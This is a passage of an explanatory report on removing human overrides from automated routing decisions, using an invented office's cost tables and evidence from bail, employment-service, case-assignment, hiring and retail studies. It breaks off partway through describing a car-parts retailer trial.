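# Removing human override from automated routing decisions: effects on learning, accountability and workload

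## What an override is and what removing it takes away

A routing decision determines which queue, person, service or procedure a case goes to next. Hospitals make these decisions when they triage patients, and employment offices make them when they sort job seekers into levels of support. Many organisations now let a model make the first choice. Here, a model is any automated system that takes in the data on a case and returns a destination. An override is a staff member's change to a decision the model has made or recommended. Staff can usually override a model when it is new, but some organisations later restrict or withdraw that right. This affects workload, what staff learn and who is accountable for misrouted cases, as well as the accuracy of the routing.

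For example, a tenant reports a damp patch on the ceiling to a landlord's repairs office. The model puts the report in the standard queue, since most damp patches can wait. A clerk who took a call that morning about a burst pipe in the flat above sends the report to the emergency plumber instead. The model's choice was reasonable given its data, but the clerk had private information, which is relevant knowledge that staff have about a case or a colleague and that the model's data do not contain.

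Lawyers and engineers call the clerk a "human in the loop". *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the term as an individual involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm, including anyone who can change, approve or carry out that decision. The definition does not require the person to contribute anything useful, so a clerk who approves every route unread is still in the loop. Who counts also depends on how broadly the loop is defined. In the paper's example, a lift no longer has an operator, but the passenger still picks the floor. Clerks who cannot change a queue, but who type the description the model uses to pick it, are in much the same position as the passenger.

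Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish people who can only stop a system from people who can choose its outcome. A driver whose route planner offers one route can only accept or reject it, which they call trivial monitoring. If the planner offers several routes, the driver's choice is the output. A case in a queue has to go somewhere, so an override in the full sense includes the power to name another destination. A clerk who can only halt the damp-patch report leaves the tenant with no repair. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses the wider term "intervention" in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which covers overriding, suspending or disregarding an output.

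### An invented office

The worked examples all use one invented office with 20 staff. It receives 10,000 cases a month, which could be repairs, benefit claims or support tickets. A model sorts them into a standard queue and an urgent specialist queue. A member of staff checks each case for one minute before it moves on, and staff override the model 800 times a month.

Each person therefore checks 500 cases a month and changes 40 of them, or 8 percent. The checks take 10,000 minutes, about 167 hours, which is roughly a month's work for one full-time employee. Of the checks, 9,200 change nothing, and the office spends 12.5 minutes checking for every override. Whether this time is well spent depends on how many of the 800 changes improve the routing and how serious a wrong route is, and the override count measures neither.

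### From free change to none

An override right is the rule that sets who may override a routing decision, in which cases, how often and with whose approval. The outcome for the damp-patch report depends on which version of the rule applies.

| Override right | What happens to the damp-patch report |
|---|---|
| Free change | The clerk moves it to the emergency plumber at once. |
| Change with a written reason | The clerk moves it and adds a line about the burst pipe. |
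| Capped change | The clerk moves it if any of the month's permitted changes remain, and if it seems worth one of them. |
| Change approved by a committee | The clerk proposes the move, and the report waits until the committee agrees. |
| Appeal afterwards | The report stays in the standard queue until the tenant complains and somebody reviews the route. |
| None | The report stays in the standard queue, whatever the clerk knows. |

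Amazon's retail division moved from free change to change with a reason under its "hands off the wheel" programme, which handed demand forecasting, stock ordering and price negotiation to software. These decisions concerned stock rather than routing, but the rights to change them worked the same way. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), managers could at first override the software easily. Later they had to justify each change, and the general push to automate made them reluctant to try. Having to write a reason adds friction, which is the time and effort it takes to check, question or change a decision. It also creates a record, whereas under free change the clerk may never tell anyone about the burst pipe.

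Capping the number of overrides per person, period or batch makes the clerk's decision harder, because the clerk must weigh the current case against cases not yet seen. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, studied such a cap at a Chinese vending-machine retailer, where one group of workers could lower the software's restocking quantities for at most two products per machine. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, worked out how a person, such as a caseworker in homelessness services, should ration a limited number of overrides. The best rule is a threshold: override now only if the gain is at least as large as the gain expected from saving the override. Suppose a clerk has one override left and two cases to come. Half of all cases offer no gain, and in the other half an override shortens the wait by ten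 days on average. Saving the override for the last case then has an expected gain of five days, so the clerk should use it on the earlier case only if it would shorten the wait by at least five days. On the last case, the clerk should use it for any gain.

Overrides can be scarce even where no rule limits them. Pokharel and colleagues point out that downstream services have limited places and managers have limited capacity for scrutiny. In the invented office, every case that staff move into the urgent specialist queue lengthens the wait for the cases already there.

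Committee approval adds a second opinion but delays the decision. The EDPS checklist recommends a similar process when two reviewers disagree, or when a reviewer disagrees with a system that reports high confidence in its output. It calls for a documented tie-breaker and, if necessary, a decision by senior management. An appeal comes later still, and it has to be started by the person affected instead of by staff. That person may not know that a faster queue existed.

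In the most restrictive systems, staff have no say in routing decisions. Peru's environmental enforcement agency tried this in 2023 when assigning legal cases to analysts, which team leaders had previously done at their own discretion. An algorithm assigned cases to some analysts with no input from team leaders, while managers continued to assign cases to other analysts (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026, *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*). Ferreira and Cermeño León caution that an algorithm whose recommendations managers could override might have had different effects.

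### Five functions of an override

People usually think of an override as a way to correct errors. Crootof and colleagues divide these errors into decisions that are factually wrong, decisions that are right in general but wrong in the case at hand, and decisions that fit the data but reproduce a bias society rejects. Their example of the second kind is a surgical risk score that assumes blood transfusions are available. A doctor whose patient refuses transfusions on religious grounds has to adjust the score.

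An override also passes private information to the organisation. In Peru, team leaders knew from daily contact which analysts wrote well, knew a given sector's case law or were reliable under time pressure, and the agency's data held none of this. At Amazon, a brand might tell its manager about a coming marketing campaign, and the manager would raise the order to meet demand that the software had not forecast. Such information can improve the handling of every later case of the same kind, not just the one corrected, provided someone records it and someone else reads the record. The EDPS therefore wants organisations to log and analyse all overrides.

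Clerks who check whether each case's route is right keep practising a judgement the office will need when the model fails. How much they learn depends on outcome feedback, which means hearing how the cases turned out.

Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a decision, correct it and bear the consequences. An override recorded under a clerk's name makes the clerk that person. Crootof and colleagues think this is fair if the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. If any of these is missing, the person may simply be blamed for a system that others designed and bought. One minute per case is enough time for only some decisions.

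The remaining function of an override is to slow decisions down. Overrides take staff time and make people wait while their cases are checked. This delay is rarely a benefit in a queue of urgent cases, but Crootof and colleagues note that it can be one when harm comes from automated decisions made too fast to stop.

An organisation that withdraws the override right loses all four benefits, though it can replace some of them by other means. Staff can report private information on a form. They can keep in practice by making shadow decisions, which they record before seeing the model's choice and which do not affect the case. But each replacement uses some of the staff time that the withdrawal was meant to save.

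### Why organisations withdraw the right, and why others keep it

The most common criticism of overrides is that people make them inconsistently or unfairly. Zhao and colleagues refer to human bias and noise. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) concludes from earlier research that both members of the public and public servants tend to override in harmful ways. The review *Man and machine* (2026) reports that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all helped to predict when judges would depart from an algorithm's advice in criminal sentencing. People may also fail to intervene where they are most needed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

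Delay was the main worry in Peru. Team leaders' discretion had often produced uneven workloads, and the agency faced a large backlog. The agency has nine months to finish a case after notifying the firm of the charges. It can extend this deadline once, by up to three months, and must archive the case if it doesn't finish in time. Ferreira and Cermeño León add that managers' choices might also have reflected favouritism.

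Wages are another consideration. A former Amazon manager told the Los Angeles Times that "a lot of expensive employees" were spending their time on work that software should do. Amazon says the programme aimed to free people to build new products, not to eliminate jobs.

A more recent argument for removing override comes from Amazon, which has been testing software that decides where warehouse employees should work. Managers have kept working around it. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Business Insider, cites internal documents in which the company argued that it could not truly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations, and named enforcement as the goal for 2026. Amazon disputes the report's premise, saying that the software is on trial at a small number of sites and that managers keep the final say on staffing. The argument has some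 force, because a recommendation that nobody follows produces no outcome to judge. But it supports enforcing the recommendations only for a trial period or on a random share of shifts.

According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, the managers said the software did not account for urgency, pulled workers away from areas that needed them, and ignored the strengths and weaknesses of individual employees. These objections concern private information, which is mostly why organisations keep overrides. Some staff may also have better judgement than the model. *Man and machine* mentions research in which a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm, and a general ban would stop those staff from overriding the model.

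Keeping the right to override does not excuse a poor model. The EDPS holds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly is badly designed and should not go into production until it is fixed, but it does not define "frequent". The invented office's 8 percent override rate could reflect a weak model, clerks with fixed habits, or clerks with information the model lacks, and each calls for a different remedy.

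### Forbidden, penalised and unseen

"Staff no longer override the model" can describe three quite different arrangements.

In one, staff see the case but may not change its route. The clerk reads about the damp patch and remembers the burst pipe, but cannot move the report. The clerk can still pass on this private information by telling a supervisor or recording a shadow decision. The clerk may also use it in a workaround, an unofficial way to get the result an override would have given, such as editing the inputs and rerunning the model. IT之家 reports that Amazon acknowledged in internal documents that some warehouses altered time records to hide working hours from the staffing software. A ban by itself may not save any time. If the invented office forbids changes but its staff still read each case for a minute, it still spends 167 hours a month on reading, and no routes change as a result.

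In some systems, staff may change the route but managers penalise them for it. Poland's employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers had formal authority to change the category. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that some local managers discouraged changes and others prohibited them, fearing scrutiny from higher authorities, so whether advisers could use that authority depended on their office. Performance targets can also penalise overrides without mentioning them. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff could in theory reject a notice, but their targets rewarded the number issued.

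Penalties of this kind are hard to detect from system records. If managers in the invented office started questioning every change and the monthly total fell from 800 to 100, the log would appear to show staff agreeing with the model more often. An auditor could not tell from it whether the missing 700 were poor changes or good ones that staff did not want to defend. The penalty would not be visible in the permission settings either, so the auditor would have to look at targets and appraisals and talk to the staff. The EDPS checklist includes stating the right to override in the task description and ensuring that staff can halt a suspect system without fear of reprisal.

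Finally, staff may no longer see the case. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MiDAS that flagged people for welfare fraud and sent them questionnaires, often to mailboxes they did not monitor. It then charged them and, if no answer came, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues stress that no person took part at any step. The system was prone to error, and after a class action the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

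Only this last arrangement is certain to free the invented office's 167 hours. It also leaves nobody to notice a burst pipe, and the office will first learn of a misrouted case from a complaint. Staff cannot record shadow decisions about cases they do not open. An office that wants to know whether its 800 monthly changes did any good therefore has to find out before it takes this step, or keep showing staff a sample of cases.

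## Testing whether staff overrides improve the routing

Staff in the invented office change 800 routes a month. To find out whether the changes help, the office has to compare the errors that occurred with those that would have occurred if every case had followed the model's route. It can count the actual errors if it keeps good records, but the hypothetical errors are harder to work out because no case takes both routes.

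### What to record

For every case, the office should log the route the model assigned, the route staff chose, the reason for any difference and the outcome. It should also log any score the model produces, so that it can later work out where the case would have gone under a different cut-off.

Some overrides do not appear in a log that records only the tool's final recommendation. Caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service use a tool that recommends how much support a job seeker should get. At the first meeting, they can correct the job seeker's details and run the tool again. Rambjer (2025) reports in *Prediction versus Discretion* that 5 percent of these first-meeting runs changed the recommendation. In those cases, such a log would show the caseworker agreeing with the tool. The Swedish agency permits these corrections, but the same kind of log would also hide unauthorized changes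 made to get a different recommendation.

Staff need to be able to explain their overrides in their own words. Swedish caseworkers who rejected a recommendation of job search assistance had to give a reason, either by choosing one of eight categories or by writing their own. They wrote their own in 86 percent of 3,161 recorded cases, which suggests that the categories did not fit. Rambjer then had to classify the written answers by hand.

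The outcome data also need checking. The Swedish agency reviewed a set of case files and found that 20 to 25 percent contained a note that the person had found work or started full-time studies, which nobody had entered in the register the agency used to train its tool. Rambjer used payroll tax records instead of the register.

Staff see the model's choice before making their own, so the logged staff choice is also not an independent opinion. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. An office therefore needs shadow decisions to learn how well its staff would route cases unaided. The ordinary log is enough for deciding whether to withdraw the override right, because that decision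 compares the model with overrides to the model without them.

### The override table

Suppose the invented office has established the right queue for each of the month's 10,000 cases. The model alone would have misrouted 1,000 of them. Of the 800 overrides, 350 corrected an error and 450 replaced a correct choice with a wrong one. The office therefore ended the month with 1,000 − 350 + 450 = 1,100 errors, 100 more than if staff had changed nothing.

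However, wrongly placing an urgent case in the standard queue costs the office €500, while a needless referral to the specialist costs only €50.

| Override | Cases | Value per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to the specialist, and was urgent | 200 | +€500 | +€100,000 |
| Moved to the standard queue, and was not urgent | 150 | +€50 | +€7,500 |
| Moved to the standard queue, but was urgent | 20 | −€500 | −€10,000 |
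| Moved to the specialist, but was not urgent | 430 | −€50 | −€21,500 |
| All overrides | 800 | | +€76,000 |

Each month, overrides that correct a wrong routing choice are worth €107,500, and overrides that spoil a correct one cost €31,500. Checking takes 167 hours at €40 an hour, or about €6,700. The net value of the overrides is therefore about €69,300 a month, even though they add errors.

This result depends on estimates of what a misplaced urgent case and a needless referral cost, and either could be off. The overrides keep a net 180 urgent cases out of the standard queue and add a net 280 needless referrals. If a needless referral costs €50, the overrides save money as long as a misplaced urgent case costs more than about €115. The €50 estimate is the more doubtful one, because overrides send a net 460 extra cases a month to the specialist and everyone already in that queue waits longer.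 If the delay raised the true cost of a needless referral to about €300, the gain would disappear.

Staff were wrong in 430 of the 630 cases they moved to the specialist, yet those moves gained €78,500 overall. They were right in 150 of the 170 cases they moved to the standard queue, but those moves lost €2,500. A misplaced urgent case costs ten times as much as a needless referral, so staff who move cases out of the urgent queue must be right at least ten times for every mistake to avoid losing money. Judging staff by the share of their overrides that were right would therefore favour those whose overrides lose money.

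The table can also overstate how well staff pick cases. The €78,500 gain may have come simply from sending more cases to the specialist. The office could have done that by lowering the model's cut-off until another 460 cases qualified. If more than 180 of those cases were urgent, the lower cut-off would do better than the overrides and need no checking. Staff should therefore be compared with a model that sends the same number of cases to the specialist.

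To measure how the overrides affect routing, the office only needs to establish the correct route for the 800 cases that staff changed. The other 9,200 would contain the same 650 errors if staff had no right to override. A sample of these 9,200 cases is still worth reviewing, because staff looked at the 650 misrouted ones and did not correct them.

### Selective labels

It is often hard to establish which route was right. If an emergency plumber finds a burst pipe, the clerk was right to send the case to the plumber. But if a job seeker receives coaching and then finds work, nobody can tell from the file whether the person would have found it anyway. This is known as the selective labels problem, in which an organisation sees only the outcome of the route taken. Cases where staff agreed with the model cannot replace the missing outcomes, since staff may have left those cases alone because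 they looked straightforward.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines an extreme form of the problem in a large city in the eastern United States, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. By law, the judges must consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm scores that risk and recommends release or detention. When a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, that person has no chance to misbehave, so nobody learns whether the judge or the algorithm was right.

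One response is to calculate the best and worst cases, assuming first that no detained defendant would have misbehaved and then that all of them would have. Angelova and colleagues did this and found that the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

They got a usable answer from the way the court assigned cases. Judges worked in rotation, so which judge a defendant got was close to random among people arrested at similar times. The method works as follows:

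1. Choose a cut-off and take all the defendants whose risk scores fall at or below it. These are the people the algorithm would release.
2. For each judge, work out what share of this group the judge released, and how many of those released went on to misbehave.
3. Plot the judges on a graph, with the release rate along one axis and the misconduct rate along the other. Draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent. Every judge saw a similar mix of defendants, so this end of the line estimates how the whole group would have behaved if released.
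4. Repeat for other cut-offs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate. Then compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

The method does not require assuming that the judges are equally good. But it needs some judges who release nearly everyone in the group, because otherwise the line must be extrapolated far beyond the data.

The invented office could use the same approach if it assigned cases at random. The approach would not work if supervisors gave the hardest cases to the most experienced clerks, because those clerks would have worse outcomes however good their judgement. Even with random assignment, 20 clerks would give a much less precise line than the 62 judges in the bail study.

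### What the bail judges' overrides achieved

The bail study covers 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode the algorithm in 18 percent of them. They detained 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 percent did better. On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. About 69 percent of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing defendants at random. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9 percent misbehaved, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent for all defendants. If that estimate is right, the defendants the judges detained were on average less risky than those they released.

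In the hypothetical office, weighting errors by cost turned a loss into a gain. But when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

The successful judges seem to have made better use of private information. In a survey, they said they gave weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances when setting bail, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also overreacted to recent events, detaining more unrelated low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

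These judges had little opportunity to learn anything the algorithm did not know. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearing generally took less than five minutes. A clerk who has just spoken to the tenant upstairs has more opportunity to learn something new, so the 90 percent figure should not be applied to offices where staff talk to the people whose cases they route.

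### How Swedish caseworkers compared with their tool

Swedish caseworkers meet the job seekers they route, though remotely. Rambjer studied 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made about people who became unemployed in 2022. In each case, the caseworker either left the job seeker to search independently or assigned a programme, such as vocational training or coaching from a private company.

The tool uses 26 pieces of information, including age, education, past unemployment and the income and unemployment levels of the person's postcode area. It predicts the chance of finding full-time work within six months and the chance of finding part-time work, and adds the two to give a score between 0 and 1. The tool recommends independent search for job seekers above a cut-off and a programme for those below it. For most of 2022 the cut-off was 0.2 during the first 250 days of unemployment. From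 September it began to rise after 180 days, so somebody with an unchanged score could move from independent search to a programme just by staying unemployed longer. Caseworkers see the recommendation but not the score.

By the agency's own figures, the tool classified only 68 percent of outcomes correctly, against 57 percent for random classification. It relied heavily on postcode data and distinguished poorly between neighbours, so caseworkers had plenty of room to improve on its classifications. They overrode it in about 13.5 percent of cases. Most overrides required no approval, but a committee had to approve moves into job search assistance.

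Job seekers booked a time online without knowing which caseworker they would meet, so Rambjer could use the same method as the bail study. Her main measure, the conditional employment rate, is the share of people a caseworker leaves to search alone who are in full-time work within six months. If a caseworker leaves 87 out of 100 people to search alone and 49 of them find work, the rate is 56 percent. A high rate means the caseworker is good at recognising who can manage without help. Caseworkers who leave fewer people to search alone can pick only the strongest candidates, so Rambjer compares each caseworker with the tool when it leaves the same share of people to search alone.

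On this measure the caseworkers did 1.3 percentage points worse than the tool, and only 20 percent of them beat it. They did 0.5 points better than random assignment would have, and 71 percent of them beat random assignment.

The agency's own rules did almost as much harm as the overrides. Ranking job seekers by the tool's raw score, without the cut-offs that change over time, would have put their conditional employment rate 2.8 points above the rate under random assignment, instead of 1.8. An organisation that tests only its staff's decisions can miss this kind of loss, because it comes from the rules managers set for turning scores into routes.

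Rambjer also looked at employment among all job seekers, including those in programmes. Compared with never overriding, the average override rate was associated with full-time employment that was 1.4 percentage points lower after six months. After twelve months, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

### When staff are pursuing a different goal

Under the conditional employment rate, every departure from the tool's ranking counts as a mistake unless it better identifies people who can find work on their own. But the Swedish agency also aims to raise overall employment, and the two goals can conflict.

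Suppose a programme has one place and two candidates. Job seeker A has a 20 percent chance of finding work alone and a 25 percent chance with the programme. B has a 40 percent chance alone and a 60 percent chance with the programme. The tool gives the place to A, who is at greater risk of unemployment, and the expected number of jobs is 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65. A caseworker who gives the place to B raises this to 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80. Yet the caseworker looks worse on the conditional employment rate, because the person left to search alone now has a 20 percent chance instead of 40 percent.

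Rambjer expresses the value of giving somebody a place as α(1 − y₀) + (1 − α)γ, where y₀ is the person's chance of finding work without the programme, γ is how much the programme adds to that chance, and α is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the policymaker puts on helping those at most risk. In the example, A should get the place if α is above about 0.43, and otherwise B should. Ranking people by y₀ alone, as the tool does, serves both the goal of helping those at most risk and the goal of helping those who gain most only if the programme adds less for people with a higher y₀. Rambjer thinks this is unlikely to hold for everybody.

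The reasons caseworkers recorded suggest that they did have other goals. The figures below are for people whom the tool recommended for job search assistance but caseworkers left to search alone. They compare the group's employment rate with the rate expected under random assignment.

| Reason for the override | Job seekers | Employment rate compared with random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Already has some work or will start a job soon | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
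| Good chance of finding work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Already gets help from an organisation run by employers and unions | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
| Declined the programme | 195 | 32.0 points lower |

When caseworkers said that somebody had a good chance of finding work, there was usually some truth in it. If poor prediction explained the whole 1.3-point loss, this group should have done worse than job seekers chosen at random. The evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison rate covers all job seekers and these people had mostly been unemployed for at least six months. Caseworkers also tended to have more time for follow-up meetings than for first ones, which may have made prediction easier.

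An override made for another purpose should be judged by whether the organisation accepts that purpose and whether the override achieved it. Under the agency's guidelines, people on company boards and people already getting help from an employers' and unions' organisation are not eligible for programmes. Caseworkers who kept them out were applying the rules, so those overrides should not count as errors even though they lower the conditional employment rate. The remedy is to give the tool the eligibility rules.

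Overrides for people who declined a programme are harder to defend. Caseworkers are supposed to listen to a job seeker's objections, but they can insist on a programme, and someone who still refuses may lose benefits. The people who declined had such a low employment rate that many of them probably needed help. Such an override looks like an error unless the file records an objection relevant to the person's needs.

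The agency accepts the aim of choosing people who would benefit most from a programme. Caseworkers do not seem to have achieved this, since employment fell over six months. But training can take longer than a year to produce benefits, and Rambjer could not reliably follow people for that long.

Fairness between groups is the most difficult case. The tool recommended programmes for 16.1 percent of immigrants and 6.6 percent of people born in Sweden, a wider gap than the difference in their job prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed the gap by assigning programmes to 15.3 percent of immigrants and 12.7 percent of the Swedish-born. Their overrides lowered employment among the Swedish-born and had no clear effect on employment among immigrants. Someone has to decide how much employment the agency should give up for more equal access, which an override table cannot determine.

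Organizations can often measure directly whether overrides serve their claimed purpose. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, studied restaurant inspectors in an American city. For eight weeks in 2016, the inspectors received lists that mixed the restaurants they had ranked highest with those ranked highest by two algorithms. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations. The other used machine learning and data from the review site Yelp. The lists were in random order, and nobody told the inspectors that some of the restaurants came from an algorithm.

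The algorithms' choices had over 50 percent more violations, weighted by seriousness, than the inspectors' own. The simple algorithm did about as well as the complex one. Yet inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices. They might have had good reasons, so in an earlier draft of the study, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues checked whether the inspectors' choices reduced travel, reached more overdue restaurants or found more serious violations. They found little sign of any of these. The published version concludes that inspectors partly had other goals but did not improve the outcomes. Selective labels are a problem here too, because inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists and nobody knows what they would have found in the rest.

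The invented office can run the same kind of check. A clerk may send a routine repair to the specialist because the tenant is frail, which is recorded in the office's table as a needless referral. If the landlord's policy is to give frail tenants priority, the clerk's override was right and the definition of "urgent" needs correcting. If clerks say they are helping frail tenants, the office can check the log to see whether the tenants they move up the queue are frail.

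### When cases are not assigned at random

Many organisations give particular cases to particular staff, so the method used for judges and caseworkers won't work there. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) shows what can be learned without it. The study covered 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked.

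Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red applicant and left a yellow or green one. They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible with that month's applicants and vacancies, because a manager with few green applicants and many vacancies is more likely to make exceptions for reasons unrelated to judgement. The override rates of clerks in the invented office would need a similar adjustment before anyone compared clerks who handle different kinds of case.

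On average, managers made 22 percent of the possible exceptions. The study compared managers at the same location with similar applicants and found that those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in the exception rate, roughly 10 percentage points, was associated with job tenures about 6 percent shorter.

That could still be unfair to the managers if the green applicants they rejected were unusually weak. Hoffman and colleagues could partly check this because some of those applicants were hired a month or more later. Green applicants whom a manager had passed over for a red one stayed about 14 percent longer than the red one did. Those passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4 percent longer, though this estimate is imprecise. There was also no gain in output per hour at the firms that measured it, so managers do not appear to have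 been choosing people who worked faster but left sooner.

The study's main weakness is that its data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would appear to have made an exception. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as hires, when this was less likely to have happened. They also warn that managers' judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs.

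### Telling good judgement from luck

A minority of the bail judges and of the Swedish caseworkers did better than the algorithm, so an office will want to know which of its own staff can do the same. Experience is a poor guide, since years on the bench did not predict which bail judges beat the algorithm, and the Swedish caseworkers who beat the tool were no more experienced than the rest. Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, found a more complicated pattern among IT support workers, who resolved some problems by hand and others with a tool that suggested solutions. Only workers with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool. The least experienced often could not tell when its advice was good. The most experienced were the best at judging the advice but tended to reject it even when it was correct, and in interviews they said they felt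 more accountable if anything went wrong.

How often people override is not a reliable guide to whether their overrides improve decisions. In the firms Hoffman and colleagues studied, more exceptions were associated with worse hires, and the better Swedish caseworkers overrode less often. Among the bail judges, however, there was no clear relationship.

The remaining evidence is each person's own results, which take time to accumulate. A clerk in the invented office makes 40 overrides a month, of which 17 or 18 are right on average. Even if all the clerks were equally good, luck alone would make their monthly counts of correct overrides range from about 11 to 24. The most serious mistakes are rarer. Staff wrongly move 20 urgent cases a month to the standard queue, an average of one per clerk. By chance, one or two of the 20 clerks would make three or more of these mistakes in a given month.

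Angelova and colleagues had at least 100 cases for each judge and still considered most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. The judges did differ, though. A judge whose first half of cases predicted a misconduct rate one point worse than the algorithm's was on average 0.69 points worse in the second half. Rambjer dealt with imprecise estimates by moving each caseworker's result towards the average, and further when the caseworker had handled fewer cases. After a year, a clerk in the invented office would have made 480 overrides, enough to estimate the share that were right to within four or five percentage points.

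## Field trials that removed or limited staff discretion

Override records show how well staff use their discretion, but not what an organisation gains or loses by removing it. Researchers study this with randomised trials, which assign staff, stores or cases to a new rule by chance. The groups are then alike on average, so a later difference in results is probably an effect of the rule. A trial also avoids the selective labels problem, because similar cases take both routes.

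Of the trials below, only the Peruvian one concerns case routing. The others concern stock, prices and loans, where staff also change or replace a model's decisions.

### Removing managers from case assignment in Peru

Ferreira and Cermeño León followed 1,405 cases and 95 legal analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in the second half of 2023. More than 60% of the analysts were new that year because the agency had hired temporary staff to clear its backlog.

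The assignment algorithm worked in four steps:

1. It divided each sector's cases evenly and at random among that sector's analysts, sharing out the cases with the nearest legal deadlines separately.
2. It selected the cases each analyst had time to handle, using the agency's estimates of how long a case of a given complexity takes.
3. It gave each selected case a start and end date for every legal stage.
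4. It repeated the process 100 times with different random divisions and kept the version in which the most cases were due to finish by 31 December.

These steps balanced the workload but ignored the analysts' skill and experience.

The agency ran the algorithm for all analysts, then deleted the case lists for one group and asked managers to assign those cases as they saw fit. In the final sample, managers assigned cases to 39 analysts and the algorithm assigned cases to the other 56.

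By the end of December, analysts had finished 44.1 percent of the cases in the managers' group and 37.8 percent in the algorithm's group. Ferreira and Cermeño León's text gives 40.4 percent as the rate for the managers' group, but that is the average across both groups. Part of the gap reflects different mixes of sectors. Within sectors, cases in the algorithm's group were 4.3 percentage points less likely to be finished on time. The study's main estimate, which also adjusts for complexity, caseload and the analysts' backgrounds, is 5.0 points.

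Neither estimate is precise. The 4.3-point figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so it alone cannot show whether the algorithm helped or did harm. The margin on the 5.0-point figure is about five points. Ferreira and Cermeño León also reshuffled 1,000 times which analysts counted as having the algorithm's lists. About 7 percent of the reshuffles produced a gap at least as large as the real one (p = 0.07), just short of the usual 5 percent standard. The agency had hoped the algorithm would speed up its work. The trial is fairly good evidence against a large improvement, and weaker evidence that the work slowed down.

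The most likely cause of a slowdown is a poorer match between cases and analysts. In the managers' group, experienced analysts' cases were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than less experienced analysts' cases. In the algorithm's group, the difference was three points and could have been due to chance. The algorithm's group also fell behind mainly on complex cases, where the gap was about 9.5 points, compared with less than one point on simpler cases.

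This explanation is plausible but unproven. With slightly different adjustments, the extra shortfall on complex cases is no longer statistically significant. After adjustment for complexity and caseload, experienced analysts were also no more likely than other analysts to finish a case on time.

The trial also cannot show how much of the managers' advantage came from their private knowledge of who wrote well or coped with pressure, and how much came from a simple rule for matching cases to analysts. A better algorithm could have applied such a rule, because the agency's records already contained the complexity of each case and the experience of its existing analysts.

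Managers' assignments do not seem to have gained speed by lowering quality. Firms were about equally likely to appeal in both groups, and fines did not detectably differ. However, the evidence on fines covers only 396 cases and is compatible with fines anywhere from 25% lower to 50% higher under the algorithm.

The agency also ran a milder trial in which it showed analysts the algorithm's suggested completion dates for a random selection of cases and left them free to ignore the dates. Cases with a date were about four percentage points more likely to finish on time, again with a wide margin of error. Nearly all the benefit appeared in the managers' group, although the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Some of the benefit may have come from analysts moving dated cases ahead of undated ones.

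Managers in the trial had fewer analysts to assign than usual, so they may have chosen more carefully than they would for a full team. A more serious limitation for decisions about overrides is that no managers received the algorithm's list with the right to change it. The trial compared managers alone with an algorithm alone, whereas an organisation that withdraws an override right starts with managers who can change the algorithm's choices.

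### Ignoring overrides in some stores

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a trial at an American car-parts retailer, where buyers decide which products the stores carry. A software tool marked slow-selling products for removal, using local car registrations, the weather and each product's sales history. Buyers could override the tool and keep a product, and they did so more than half the time, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). For 12 months, the retailer followed the overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, which it selected at random. The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

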